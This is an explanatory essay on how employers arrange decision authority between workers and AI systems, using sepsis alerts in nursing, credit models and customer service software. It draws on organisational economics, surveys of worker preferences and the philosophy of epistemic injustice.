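# Designing human-AI teams that preserve workers' decision authority and epistemic agency

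## What does it mean for a worker to hold a decision alongside an AI?

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system both contribute to the same task. For example, a loan officer sees a risk score next to an application, a radiologist opens a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious area, or a nurse looks after a patient whose record a program rechecks every few minutes for signs of decline. Somebody still has to decide what happens next, and an employer who brings in the software also chooses, sometimes without noticing, who that will be. Research on this choice draws on the economics of organisations, the philosophy of knowledge and experiments in human-computer interaction.

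Public debate about AI at work is mostly about whether people will keep their jobs. *When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) instead raises the worry that people may keep their jobs but lose the right to make decisions in them. Stating this worry precisely requires a few concepts, most of which are older than AI.

### Formal and real authority

Decision authority, or a decision right, is the recognised right to settle a question at work and have the choice carried out. A worker holds it over particular questions. For example, a nurse may have the right to decide when to recheck a patient's blood pressure but not which drug to give. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, likewise treats authority as something a team assigns action by action. Authority belongs to whoever may turn a recommendation into a decision with consequences.

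However, someone can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They noted that shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

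Their model shows why this happens even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. A superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike at the outset, and some of the projects would turn out very badly. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects would yield. The superior succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If she fails and he succeeds, her best course is to approve his proposal, because she cannot tell the projects apart and a blind choice might land on a disaster. His favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of what her own would have been worth to her; α measures how far their interests agree. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

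EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value of her favourite project and g(E) is what the effort of learning costs her. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, and they occur with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a busy superior gets to the bottom of things one time in five and her subordinate nine times in ten. She then makes the choice in 20% of cases, he in effect makes it in 72%, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens. She had the right to decide in every one of them.

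Among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, which is a fair description of a hospital ward.

A worker can take the superior's place in this model, and an AI system the subordinate's. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this substitution for managers and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. But unlike the subordinate in the model, a hospital alarm has no interests of its own. People chose its threshold, its inputs and the protocol attached to its output. So when control passes "to the software", much of it passes to the vendor and to the managers who configured the system, and they may never meet the patient.

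The worker can also be better informed than the AI. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, applies the same pair of terms to AI and links real authority to the worker, who has the contextual judgement. The two readings are compatible because, in this theory, real authority belongs to whoever is better informed, and that varies from case to case. The value of a worker's sign-off then depends on practical conditions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and either override the recommendation or escalate it.

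### Epistemic agency

Authority is about who controls the outcome, which leaves open how an organisation treats the worker as someone who knows things. Philosophers use the term epistemic agency for a person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence, form a judgement, act on it and answer for it ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Malone and colleagues add that recognising this capacity in a worker means trusting her, as a relevant expert, to make decisions and holding her accountable for them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses a broader definition, the ability to bring about changes in knowledge in a goal-directed way, which raises the question of whether AI agents have it too. The narrower definition is more useful for understanding workers' situation.

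Three parts of this capacity matter at work: forming a judgement, having it count, and answering for it. A nurse forms a judgement when she examines a patient and concludes that his fast pulse comes from pain, not infection. Her judgement counts if what happens to the patient depends on it. She answers for it if she must justify it afterwards and bear the consequences. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of how researchers write about AI in higher education, similarly distinguishes between acting, having the standing to judge and endorse, and being accountable. It finds that much of the literature does not separate such concerns.

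Forming a judgement, having it affect the decision, and answering for the outcome are worth distinguishing because an employer can remove one and leave the others. A nurse may form a sound judgement that changes nothing, or have to answer for a treatment she argued against. A worker's ability to form judgements is also easier to undermine than it looks. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that freedom of action does not amount to epistemic agency where the surroundings systematically reward disengagement. A nurse who may reject any alert, but has two minutes per patient and gains nothing by looking further, will probably not form much of a view.

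### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that someone or something is competent and truthful, and it inclines a person to rely on them. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation, whatever one thinks of its source. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and stressed that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Trust and reliance can also differ when nobody is forced to use the system. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. One of them knew that the AI made mistakes and used it anyway, because nobody was there to judge the question.

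Researchers studying whether people use advice well look for appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own view when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement does not establish appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without judging whether any of its advice is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers see trust as reliance plus some further element, though they disagree about what that element is. Annette Baier proposed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. By that standard, people can rely on sepsis software but cannot trust it, so the definition above is broader than Baier's.

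Her standard is more revealing when applied to the hospital and the nurse. A hospital can rely on its nurses around the clock while trusting them with very little. Trusting people involves leaving them some discretion, and according to the encyclopedia, beyond some point, the more one monitors and constrains them, the less one trusts them.

### One decision, five arrangements

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. Many hospitals run software that computes a patient's sepsis risk from their record and raises an alert. It can catch signs a person may miss. In the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. He says a model can combine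 that trend with the nurse's free-text notes and an old illness the patient forgot to mention. The nurse, meanwhile, can observe the patient directly.

Suppose an alert appears and she doubts it. The decision is whether to start the hospital's sepsis protocol now, which typically means blood tests and intravenous fluids. Assume that this decision was hers before the software arrived. The hospital can now arrange it in five ways.

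| Arrangement | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The nurse decides and may consult the software | The nurse | The nurse |
| 2. She must consult it before she decides | The nurse | Mostly the nurse, less so as alerts multiply and time runs short |
| 3. She needs its agreement, or a supervisor's permission, to depart from it | The nurse if she agrees with the alert; the supervisor, if there is one, when she does not | Those who set the alert and the protocol, unless the supervisor looks into the case |
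| 4. She carries out what it says | Hospital management, through the protocol | Those who configured the software and wrote the protocol |
| 5. It acts and notifies her | Hospital management | The same people; she can at most react afterwards |

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a hospital trial in which alerts prompted staff to review a patient but did not require them to. Of the 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. This nearly even split suggests that staff were in practice free to decide whether to act on an alert.

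Compulsory consultation is formally a small change, but it takes up workers' attention. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse interviewed for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which drew them away from patients already known to be at high risk. In Aghion and Tirole's terms this is overload, because the nurse keeps the right to decide but has less time to find out what she would need to know. Some rules go further and move the decision to another person. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a hospital system's written instruction for a simpler, rule-based alarm, directs the nurse to notify the responsible clinician "to receive direction on patient care" and to document that she did so.

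A nurse who needs permission to override an AI alert can act on her own judgment only when she agrees with the alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a case that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, described to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but Beebe was sure it had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. By her account, she needed a physician's approval to override it and risked discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood despite not trusting the alert. The test came back negative. The hospital said that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that its physicians and nurses had ultimate authority. The two sides therefore disagreed even about who held formal authority. If the hospital was right, Beebe had authority that she did not know about and so could not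 use.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was expected to simply carry out an instruction prompted by an alert. According to Scientific American, the alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start fluids. He found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a rapid infusion could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. In the report carried by Euronews (2025), the patient received a slow infusion instead. In both versions, Hart voiced his judgement but it had no effect at first, and it prevailed because someone with the formal authority to depart from the protocol happened to be within earshot.

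A union survey gives a rough idea of how common these arrangements are. National Nurses United, which campaigns on the issue, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The nurses were reporting their understanding of the rules, which an employer may describe differently, as Beebe's case shows.

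The nearest example of software that acts by itself is a general alarm for patients in decline. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that a program at RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the highest threshold, the program notifies the rapid response team without waiting for anyone at the bedside to decide. The share of high-risk hospital stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. Only the call to the team is automatic, and the specialists who arrive still decide on treatment, so one patient's care can involve several of the five arrangements at once. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.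 The researchers, quoted in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, credit staff training and alerts along with the automatic notifications. The five arrangements are ranked by how much a nurse decides, and a patient may do well under any of them.

A nurse can have the same contract, title, hours and salary whether she may ignore the software or must obey it, so employment statistics would not show the difference. Espinal Maya illustrates this with two manufacturers that buy the same AI. One sends its recommendations to supervisors, who pass instructions down, and the other lets operators act on them or override them. In the paper's example, the second firm does much better, but the evidence cited comes from studies of what happens when people get an AI tool, and those studies did not change who had the right to decide. Only 14 of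 the 120 papers Espinal Maya reviewed dealt directly with decision authority.

### Deciding with an AI, and having an AI decide about you

In all five arrangements, the decision concerns a patient. Software also makes decisions about the nurse, including which shifts she works, how her performance is rated, and whether she is disciplined or dismissed. Using software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers is called algorithmic management. People who discuss AI at work often conflate it with the question of who decides about the patient.

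On the same night, a worker can have at least some say in one AI system's decisions and be merely an input to another's. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She works a shift she had asked not to work, because in a whole week she could find nobody who could override the scheduling system. Later that night she checks AI-generated orders for a patient and suggests corrections. Monitoring of nurses also seems to be widespread. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reported a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said that their behaviour was tracked. For nurses who find shifts through gig-work apps, the AI Now Institute's *Nurses sound alarm as Uber for nursing apps push to deregulate healthcare* (2026) points to AI-driven pricing and performance surveillance.

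The two positions call for different protections. A nurse who decides about patients needs the right to act on her own judgement. When software decides about her, she first needs a way to learn the reasons and contest the result with a person who can change it. Managers usually drew up the rota already, so a scheduling program may not take any formal authority from the nurse, but she loses a manager she could have argued with. Scheduling can also become a decision that nurses make with an AI, if they draw up their own rota and use software to test it for gaps. Malone and colleagues count control over shifts as one of the ways workers exercise agency.

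Decisions about the worker can also undo her authority over the work. Imagine a hospital that lets nurses override any sepsis alert but also runs a program that counts overrides and feeds the count into performance reviews. Officially, the nurse makes the decision and consults the alert software. After a few poor reviews, she may well start following every alert, even though the rule still lets her override them.

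## Why is keeping the job not enough?

Governments and employers that worry about automation mostly try to keep people in work or support them when they lose it. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, runs a task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists among its core objectives defining the skills that future jobs will need and planning how to retrain workers for "AI-augmented roles". Retraining workers for these roles does not settle what they may decide in them, and Malone and colleagues argue that neglecting this question can do harm.

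### The argument

In the ordinary picture of automation, a worker and an AI system compete for one job. The job is a rivalrous good, meaning that only one of them can have it, and the AI can win by performing better or costing less. There are then two kinds of remedy. Society can soften the loss with income support or training for another sector, or developers can build the AI to work alongside the person, so that nobody has to leave. The second looks better because the worker keeps her salary and her place among her colleagues.

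Malone and colleagues object that a worker who keeps her job may still lose much of what made it worth having. If the AI performs well, her employer may require her to consult it, agree with it or defer to it before she acts. The employer may insist that the software only double-checks her work, but by Malone and colleagues' test, she is in a subordinate role if a course of action goes ahead only when her decision matches the algorithm's.

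Suppose a loan officer used to approve small business loans herself, but can now approve one only if a credit model also recommends it. She sees as many applicants as before and earns the same, but her judgement that a business is sound is no longer enough to get it a loan. She would not count as subordinate by this test if she only had to look at the model's score before deciding, although Malone and colleagues list compulsory consultation together with compulsory agreement.

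The next step connects authority with dignity. When an outcome issues from a worker's own judgement, she can reasonably answer for it and take credit if it goes well. Malone and colleagues hold that much of the meaning and dignity of work comes from this, and that a person who serves at the algorithm's discretion is liable to feel alienated even on full pay. (Whether she has also suffered an injustice is a further question, which depends partly on why her employer trusts her less.)

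Keeping the job does not guarantee keeping what was valuable in it, and the remedy can even cause that loss. Before the credit model arrived, the loan officer's answer was the only one. A model that does her task produces a second answer for every application, and as soon as the two differ, somebody needs a rule about which prevails. The remedy may not even protect her job for long, because her employer can now compare her record with the model's. This is why Malone and colleagues prefer adversarial collaboration, in which the AI looks for weaknesses in the worker's reasons and does not offer a rival answer.

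Needing someone's agreement is an ordinary part of working life, but it seems to matter whether the worker's reasons can change the other party's decision. Many hospitals have a second nurse check a dangerous drug before the first one gives it, and firms often want two signatures on a large payment. Few people find this degrading. The second nurse can look at the chart, listen to an explanation and change her mind, whereas the credit model's risk score stays the same however good the objection is. A language model that reads the worker's objection and revises its recommendation would be closer to the second nurse, provided that it did so because the objection was sound and not merely because she objected.

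Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, also supports this argument. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that such deference interferes with operators' autonomous agency and with their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. If a nurse owes that judgement to her patient, a hospital can't make up for its loss by paying her well, because the patient has lost something too.

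### Do people value deciding for its own sake?

The argument depends on the empirical premise that people value making decisions, not only the pay. Malone and colleagues do not test this premise, and it is hard to test, since someone may want to keep a decision only because she expects a better result if she makes it herself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project that affected her own earnings and those of a partner, the agent. Whoever chose the project also chose how much effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success but cost more. The principal could keep the right to choose or pass it to the agent, and she stated the lowest effort by the agent for which she would pass it on.

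That threshold shows what she wanted in exchange for control. At this level of effort, she should be indifferent between the gamble she would create by deciding herself and the one she would face if the agent decided. In a second part of the experiment, she saw the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing left to decide, and stated what certain sum each was worth to her. If she had cared only about money, the two sums would have been equal.

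Bartling and colleagues found that participants, on average, valued the gamble they demanded for giving up control 16.7% more highly than the gamble they would have had by keeping it. At that rate, someone whose own choice was worth 100 francs to her would give it up only for something worth about 117 francs. The large majority of participants demanded a premium of this kind. Risk aversion cannot easily explain it, because each participant valued both gambles and those valuations already reflected the risk.

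This is good evidence that the premise is true of people in general, but weaker evidence of how much it matters at work. The participants were deciding about modest sums of their own money, and no expertise was at stake. A nurse may care more about a decision she trained for years to make, or she may care less because an error could kill someone and she might be glad to share the responsibility. Whoever held the right to decide in the experiment also made the actual choice, so we can't assume that workers would value a formal right to decide as much when someone else has the real authority.

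### How much control do workers want?

A more direct approach is to ask workers about their own tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, covering 844 tasks done on a computer. Before rating a task, the workers considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

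For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer favoured automation, scoring above the midpoint of 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, given in 69% of the favourable or neutral responses. Average answers were rarely strong in either direction, with about 7% of tasks at 4 or more and about 6% at 2 or less. People were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a favourable average. One respondent said, "I create my design by myself. For research, I use AI".

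Shao and colleagues also used their Human Agency Scale. At level 1 the AI handles the task alone, at level 3 person and AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The survey also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task required. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less involvement on the remaining tasks, about a quarter of the total.

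These figures are only indirect evidence about whether workers want to share decisions equally with AI. Workers were asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about involvement. A person can be heavily involved in a task by supplying information and correcting errors while someone else makes every important decision. Equal partnership also leaves unclear what happens when the partners disagree, which is when authority matters.

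Most workers do not seem to think first of decision rights when they think about AI. When Shao and colleagues asked participants how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings unprompted. Of these, 45% doubted that the AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared replacement, and 16.3% felt it lacked human qualities, a category that included the wish to keep control over decisions. That last group is under 5% of everyone surveyed. Many participants may never have had an AI overrule them, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back for fear of their employers. AI agents have also become far more capable since early 2025, so these preferences may have changed.

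### What happens in the jobs that remain?

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, give some reason to doubt the common hope that AI will take the chores and leave people the interesting parts. If that happened, a retained worker might have more to decide than before. They asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on questions such as whether the task made them happy and whether they were free to decide how to do it. To cover more of the economy, they then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 10,131 tasks in the role of a worker. They used a patent-based index to classify tasks as exposed to AI, and compared the ratings of computer-based tasks that were likely to be exposed with those that were not, allowing for differences between sectors and occupations.

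The tasks exposed to AI scored higher on freedom, happiness and creativity. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. One exposed task is an art director's first layout sketch, which a model can now produce for the director to refine.

The differences were small. Ranjit and colleagues counted a gap of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as meaningful, whereas the language model's ratings typically differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points. Workers disagreed with one another nearly as much, and random errors of this size cancel out over thousands of tasks. But if the model consistently overrated how good design work feels, adding more tasks would not correct the error. The analysis using only human ratings eases this concern, because it reproduced six of the seven differences, including those for freedom and happiness,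 though not the one for creativity.

Exposure also means only that AI could plausibly perform a task or speed it up considerably. The employer decides whether the art director still chooses the layout. So the study does not show that workers are losing the decisions they enjoy, but it undermines the assumption that dull tasks will be automated first. Investment may not follow workers' wishes either. Shao and colleagues matched Y Combinator start-ups to tasks, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers were less inclined to automate.

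*AI and Job Quality*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, shows most clearly how much the employer's choice matters. It draws on interviews with customer service agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States, all conducted before today's generative AI. The Indian agents used software that listened to their calls, suggested solutions to the customer's problem and warned them when a conversation sounded heated. Some employers told agents to treat these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups could recall cases where they thought the AI was wrong, but those free to use their own judgement felt more autonomy and more control over the quality of their service.

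This comparison is close to a natural experiment on Malone and colleagues' argument, though it lacks random assignment and reported numbers. Employers who demand obedience may also differ in other ways that make agents feel powerless. Still, the comparison supports the claim that people can keep their jobs but lose autonomy because of how they must use AI. It also complicates the claim that AI that offers its own recommendations is to blame, since the same kind of software left one group of agents with considerable discretion. Malone and colleagues could reply that these agents had discretion only as long as their employers allowed it. A manager can make the suggestions mandatory with one email, without changing the software. It seems that the employer's rule directly causes the loss of autonomy, and that AI recommendations make such a rule easy to adopt.

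Partnership on AI also found that agents whose employers used the software for coaching could put its feedback in context and adopt what made sense. When employers used the feedback in performance reviews, the context was often lost and the results seemed arbitrary. At all three sites, workers largely agreed that AI had made their work less intellectually challenging. Many welcomed the easier work, but many others would have preferred more of a challenge.

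Generative AI has since brought this kind of change to offices and hospitals. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises research at more than 20 companies and describes a general shift from carrying out tasks to supervising them. A customer service representative who used to talk to customers may now monitor a bot's conversations with them. One insurer plans to have an AI gather and summarise information for the field agents who assess properties. The agents would review this information instead of finding and compiling it themselves.

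Supervision can be demanding and well paid, as it is for people who run nuclear plants. It can also mean watching automated factory machinery for lower wages, or checking tedious AI output for mistakes. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of generative AI on the skills that jobs require, and conclude that the outcome is largely up to employers. In many cases, employees had considerable discretion over how to use the tools. In others, AI features arrived in software the company already used, and neither the company nor its workers could choose whether to adopt them.

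One use they describe could affect epistemic agency in a less obvious way. Staff at an investment firm used to ask experts around the company for input when writing client proposals. The firm explored having an AI draft the experts' answers from content the firm had already approved, in effect predicting what they would say. This saves the experts from answering the same questions repeatedly, and someone with relevant knowledge still has to review the draft. But if colleagues stop asking, an expert has fewer chances to say that she has changed her mind. She would keep her job and all her formal decision rights, but her current judgement would count for less. So far this is only a possibility, although one financial organisation told the researchers it was concerned that teams were collaborating less as they used more generative AI.

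Armstrong and Shah relied heavily on technical leaders and managers, who may not notice when staff lose influence. Their definition of a better job covers wages, upward mobility, safety, engagement and flexibility, but not decision authority, so a job could improve by most of these measures while the worker decided less.

### What can be said for job retention?

Defenders of the usual remedies can fairly reply that workers gladly hand over a lot of their work. Doctors and nurses in the hospitals Armstrong and Shah studied were spending evenings on notes and patient messages, and software that drafts these takes away little that anyone wanted to keep. Most of the African data annotators preferred working with the AI, which spared them from outlining the same object in frame after frame of video. When it was inaccurate, however, many would rather have done the whole task by hand than hunt for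 its mistakes. That preference suggests that it matters who decides to delegate. A worker who chooses to delegate a task has exercised her authority, and she keeps it if she can take the task back. The harm Malone and colleagues describe arises when someone else makes that choice for her.

Authority is also not the only source of meaning at work. Some of the American warehouse workers took more pride in their jobs because AI helped them avoid errors such as putting an item in the wrong place, even though they had no more discretion than before and some probably had less. People can also find meaning in being useful to others or supporting a family. Malone and colleagues allow for other sources when they say that "much of" the meaning and dignity of work comes from exercising agency, but they give no way to tell how large that share is.

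Losing one's income may well be the more serious harm. Malone and colleagues list what can go with it, including health insurance and investment in the surrounding community. Someone who is dismissed loses her say in decisions at work as well as her salary, so for most people a job with little authority is still better than no job. Consistent with this, Bartling and colleagues found that people want roughly a sixth more to give up a choice. That premium cannot be converted into wages, but it shows a real preference, though hardly one for which people would risk their livelihood. A government with a limited budget could reasonably deal with unemployment first.

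Retention policy was never meant to ensure the quality of jobs. A retraining programme succeeds if its graduates find work, even if their new employers let them make few decisions. To that extent, Malone and colleagues have found a gap between policies more than a mistake in any one of them. The exception is the proposal to protect a worker's dignity by placing an AI alongside her, because that arrangement can itself damage her dignity.

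Workers can keep their jobs and still lose the authority to make decisions, and a policy that protects their jobs may do nothing for that authority or may even weaken it. A hospital could promise its nurses that it will not dismiss anyone because of AI, keep that promise for ten years, and in the same period move every decision about sepsis from the nurses to a protocol. To prevent this, the nurses would have to negotiate about those decisions separately. This argument does not establish how often such losses happen, or that every decision is worth keeping. It is strongest where a worker is competent to decide, wants to go on deciding, and can act only if an AI agrees.

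## Is a worker who must defer to an AI wronged as a knower?

A worker can lose authority over a decision without being wronged, just as she can lose a promotion to a better candidate. But Malone and colleagues argue that an employer who makes a competent worker defer to an AI harms her as a knower, and sometimes does her an injustice. Both ideas come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* examined how people treat one another unfairly as sources of knowledge.

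### Fricker's two forms of injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves (a credibility deficit) because of a prejudice about her identity, such as her sex, race or class. Suppose a technician reports that a pump is about to fail, and the plant manager ignores her because he assumes that women don't understand machinery. This is testimonial injustice even if he doesn't think she is lying or realise that he is prejudiced. If he had ignored her because her last five warnings were false alarms, he would only have been judging her reliability. His prejudice also hurts everyone else at the plant, because the pump will fail.

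Hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation) occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience because groups like theirs had little part in shaping those concepts. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have known something was wrong but struggled to explain to the personnel office why she was resigning. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) distinguish this inability to articulate an account from testimonial injustice, in which people discredit the account a victim gives.

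Something like the second form may affect workers who object to AI. On the UC Davis cancer ward where Melissa Beebe works, the hospital tried out a chest sensor that sent nurses alerts about patients' vital signs. She asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond, and she told Scientific American that she felt managers took such questions as resistance to technology. That label is familiar, whereas few people have a name for what a nurse loses when an alert displaces her judgement. Lisa Rodgers, a labour lawyer writing on the UK Labour Law Blog (2026), sees a similar gap in employment law. The law treats workers as having agreed to their employer's control when they took the job, so they find it hard to present that control as a wrong. Beebe, however, explained her concerns perfectly well, which suggests that the trouble lay more in how managers heard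 them. (The hospital eventually dropped the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.)

### Harm, injustice and two cases

Malone and colleagues hold that an employer does a competent worker an epistemic harm when it fails to recognise her epistemic agency. The harm becomes an epistemic injustice when identity prejudice explains the failure. A hospital that makes every nurse obey its sepsis alerts may harm all of them. If it imposed the rule only on nurses trained abroad, because managers looked down on them, it would also treat those nurses unjustly. The two wrongs need different remedies, because the hospital could end the unequal treatment by making every nurse obey, which would spread the harm to more nurses.

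In their first case, two patients can each consult a male doctor, a female doctor or an AI, all trustworthy enough. The evidence doesn't settle which to choose, so a slight prejudice can decide it. If the patients trust the man most, the AI next and the woman least, the woman gets no patient. Across a health system, AI would then replace female doctors and leave male doctors in place, even though the women were just as good and nobody designed the software to have this effect.

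This story requires a real gap in trust between male and female doctors, with trust in the AI falling between the two. The evidence for the gap is mixed. Madanay, Bundorf and Ubel (2025), in *Physician Gender and Patient Perceptions of Interpersonal and Technical Skills*, analysed 345,053 online reviews of American doctors. Women had 9% higher odds of receiving a negative comment about their technical competence. Among primary care doctors who received such a comment, women had 40% lower odds than men of still getting four or five stars. Reviews can't establish whether the patients had received equally good care. Solnick (2020), in *Effect of physician gender and race*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in which 3,592 people online evaluated simulated doctors. Average scores for satisfaction and confidence were 66.1 for white men, 66.5 for white women, 67.0 for Black men and 67.4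 for Black women, with no significant differences. However, these participants were not ill and had little at stake.

Neither study included an AI among the doctors. If the average gap is as small as these results suggest, patients would have to trust an AI slightly more than the women and slightly less than the men for it to displace only the women, though some patients surely have stronger prejudices. The star ratings also suggest that a patient who takes an AI's disagreement as a sign of the doctor's mistake may hold it against a woman more than against a man.

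In the second case, a hospital lets doctors use their own discretion but requires nurses to reach agreement with an AI before acting. Everyone keeps their job and salary. Nursing is mostly female, and Malone and colleagues treat medicine as male-dominated, so the loss of discretion falls mostly on women. They add that the same pattern could follow class or race, and that a surgeon's social standing softens such a loss in a way that a nurse's does not.

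The hospital could answer that doctors train for longer and have broader legal powers, but whether this justifies giving them extra discretion depends on the decision. It is a good reason to let a doctor choose the drug, and a weaker reason to trust the doctor over a nurse on whether a patient looks worse than he did an hour ago. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that when a doctor and a nurse disagree about what is really happening, the nurse is the one to believe.

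There is some evidence that rank matters in practice. Some nurses in the National Nurses United survey needed permission from a physician or supervisor to override an AI, but the survey covered only nurses, so it does not show how much discretion doctors in the same hospitals kept. Evidence on whether sex or race matters within one occupation is harder to find, and Malone and colleagues call for research into where these harms occur and whether prejudice makes them unequal.

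Such research would need to compare how often workers' objections to an AI are right with how often managers accept them. If Black nurses' objections proved right as often as white nurses' but managers accepted them less often, that would be good evidence of a credibility deficit. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) similarly represents several kinds of epistemic injustice as shortfalls from an ideal. In practice, though, nobody may ever learn whether a rejected objection was right. If a nurse doubts an alert and the patient gets antibiotics anyway, his recovery doesn't show whether he needed them.

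### What if the AI is more accurate?

Malone and colleagues assume that the worker deserves more trust than she gets. But if the AI is better at the task, an employer who trusts her less may be judging her reliability correctly, in which case she suffers no credibility deficit.

The philosophical version of this objection is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) sets out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before rejecting its conclusion. According to the argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, and weighing your own reasons alongside it only lowers your accuracy.

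Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a nurse 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the nurse wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18/26, or about 69%, of those. A manager who knows only their track records should side with the AI whenever the two disagree, and doing so does not insult the nurse.

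But the nurse is still right in nearly a third of their disagreements, and she can often give reasons to think a particular case is one of them. Lange argues that an AI's output should count as a weighty reason alongside the user's own reasons, without replacing them. On this account, the user should hold back from deferring, or reconsider, if the question lies outside the system's validated area, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse who refused to give fluids, had such a reason when he found the dialysis catheter. A superior who hears about the catheter and only repeats that there is a sepsis alert gives him less credit than he deserves, however accurate the alerts are on average.

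Lange's account protects workers less than it first appears to, because it requires the user to defer when none of the four circumstances applies. A radiologist who has the same scan as the AI and merely reads it differently would have no ground for resisting. Lange also judged in 2025 that few AI systems met the conditions for being treated as authorities. Any defence of workers that depends on this will weaken as the systems improve.

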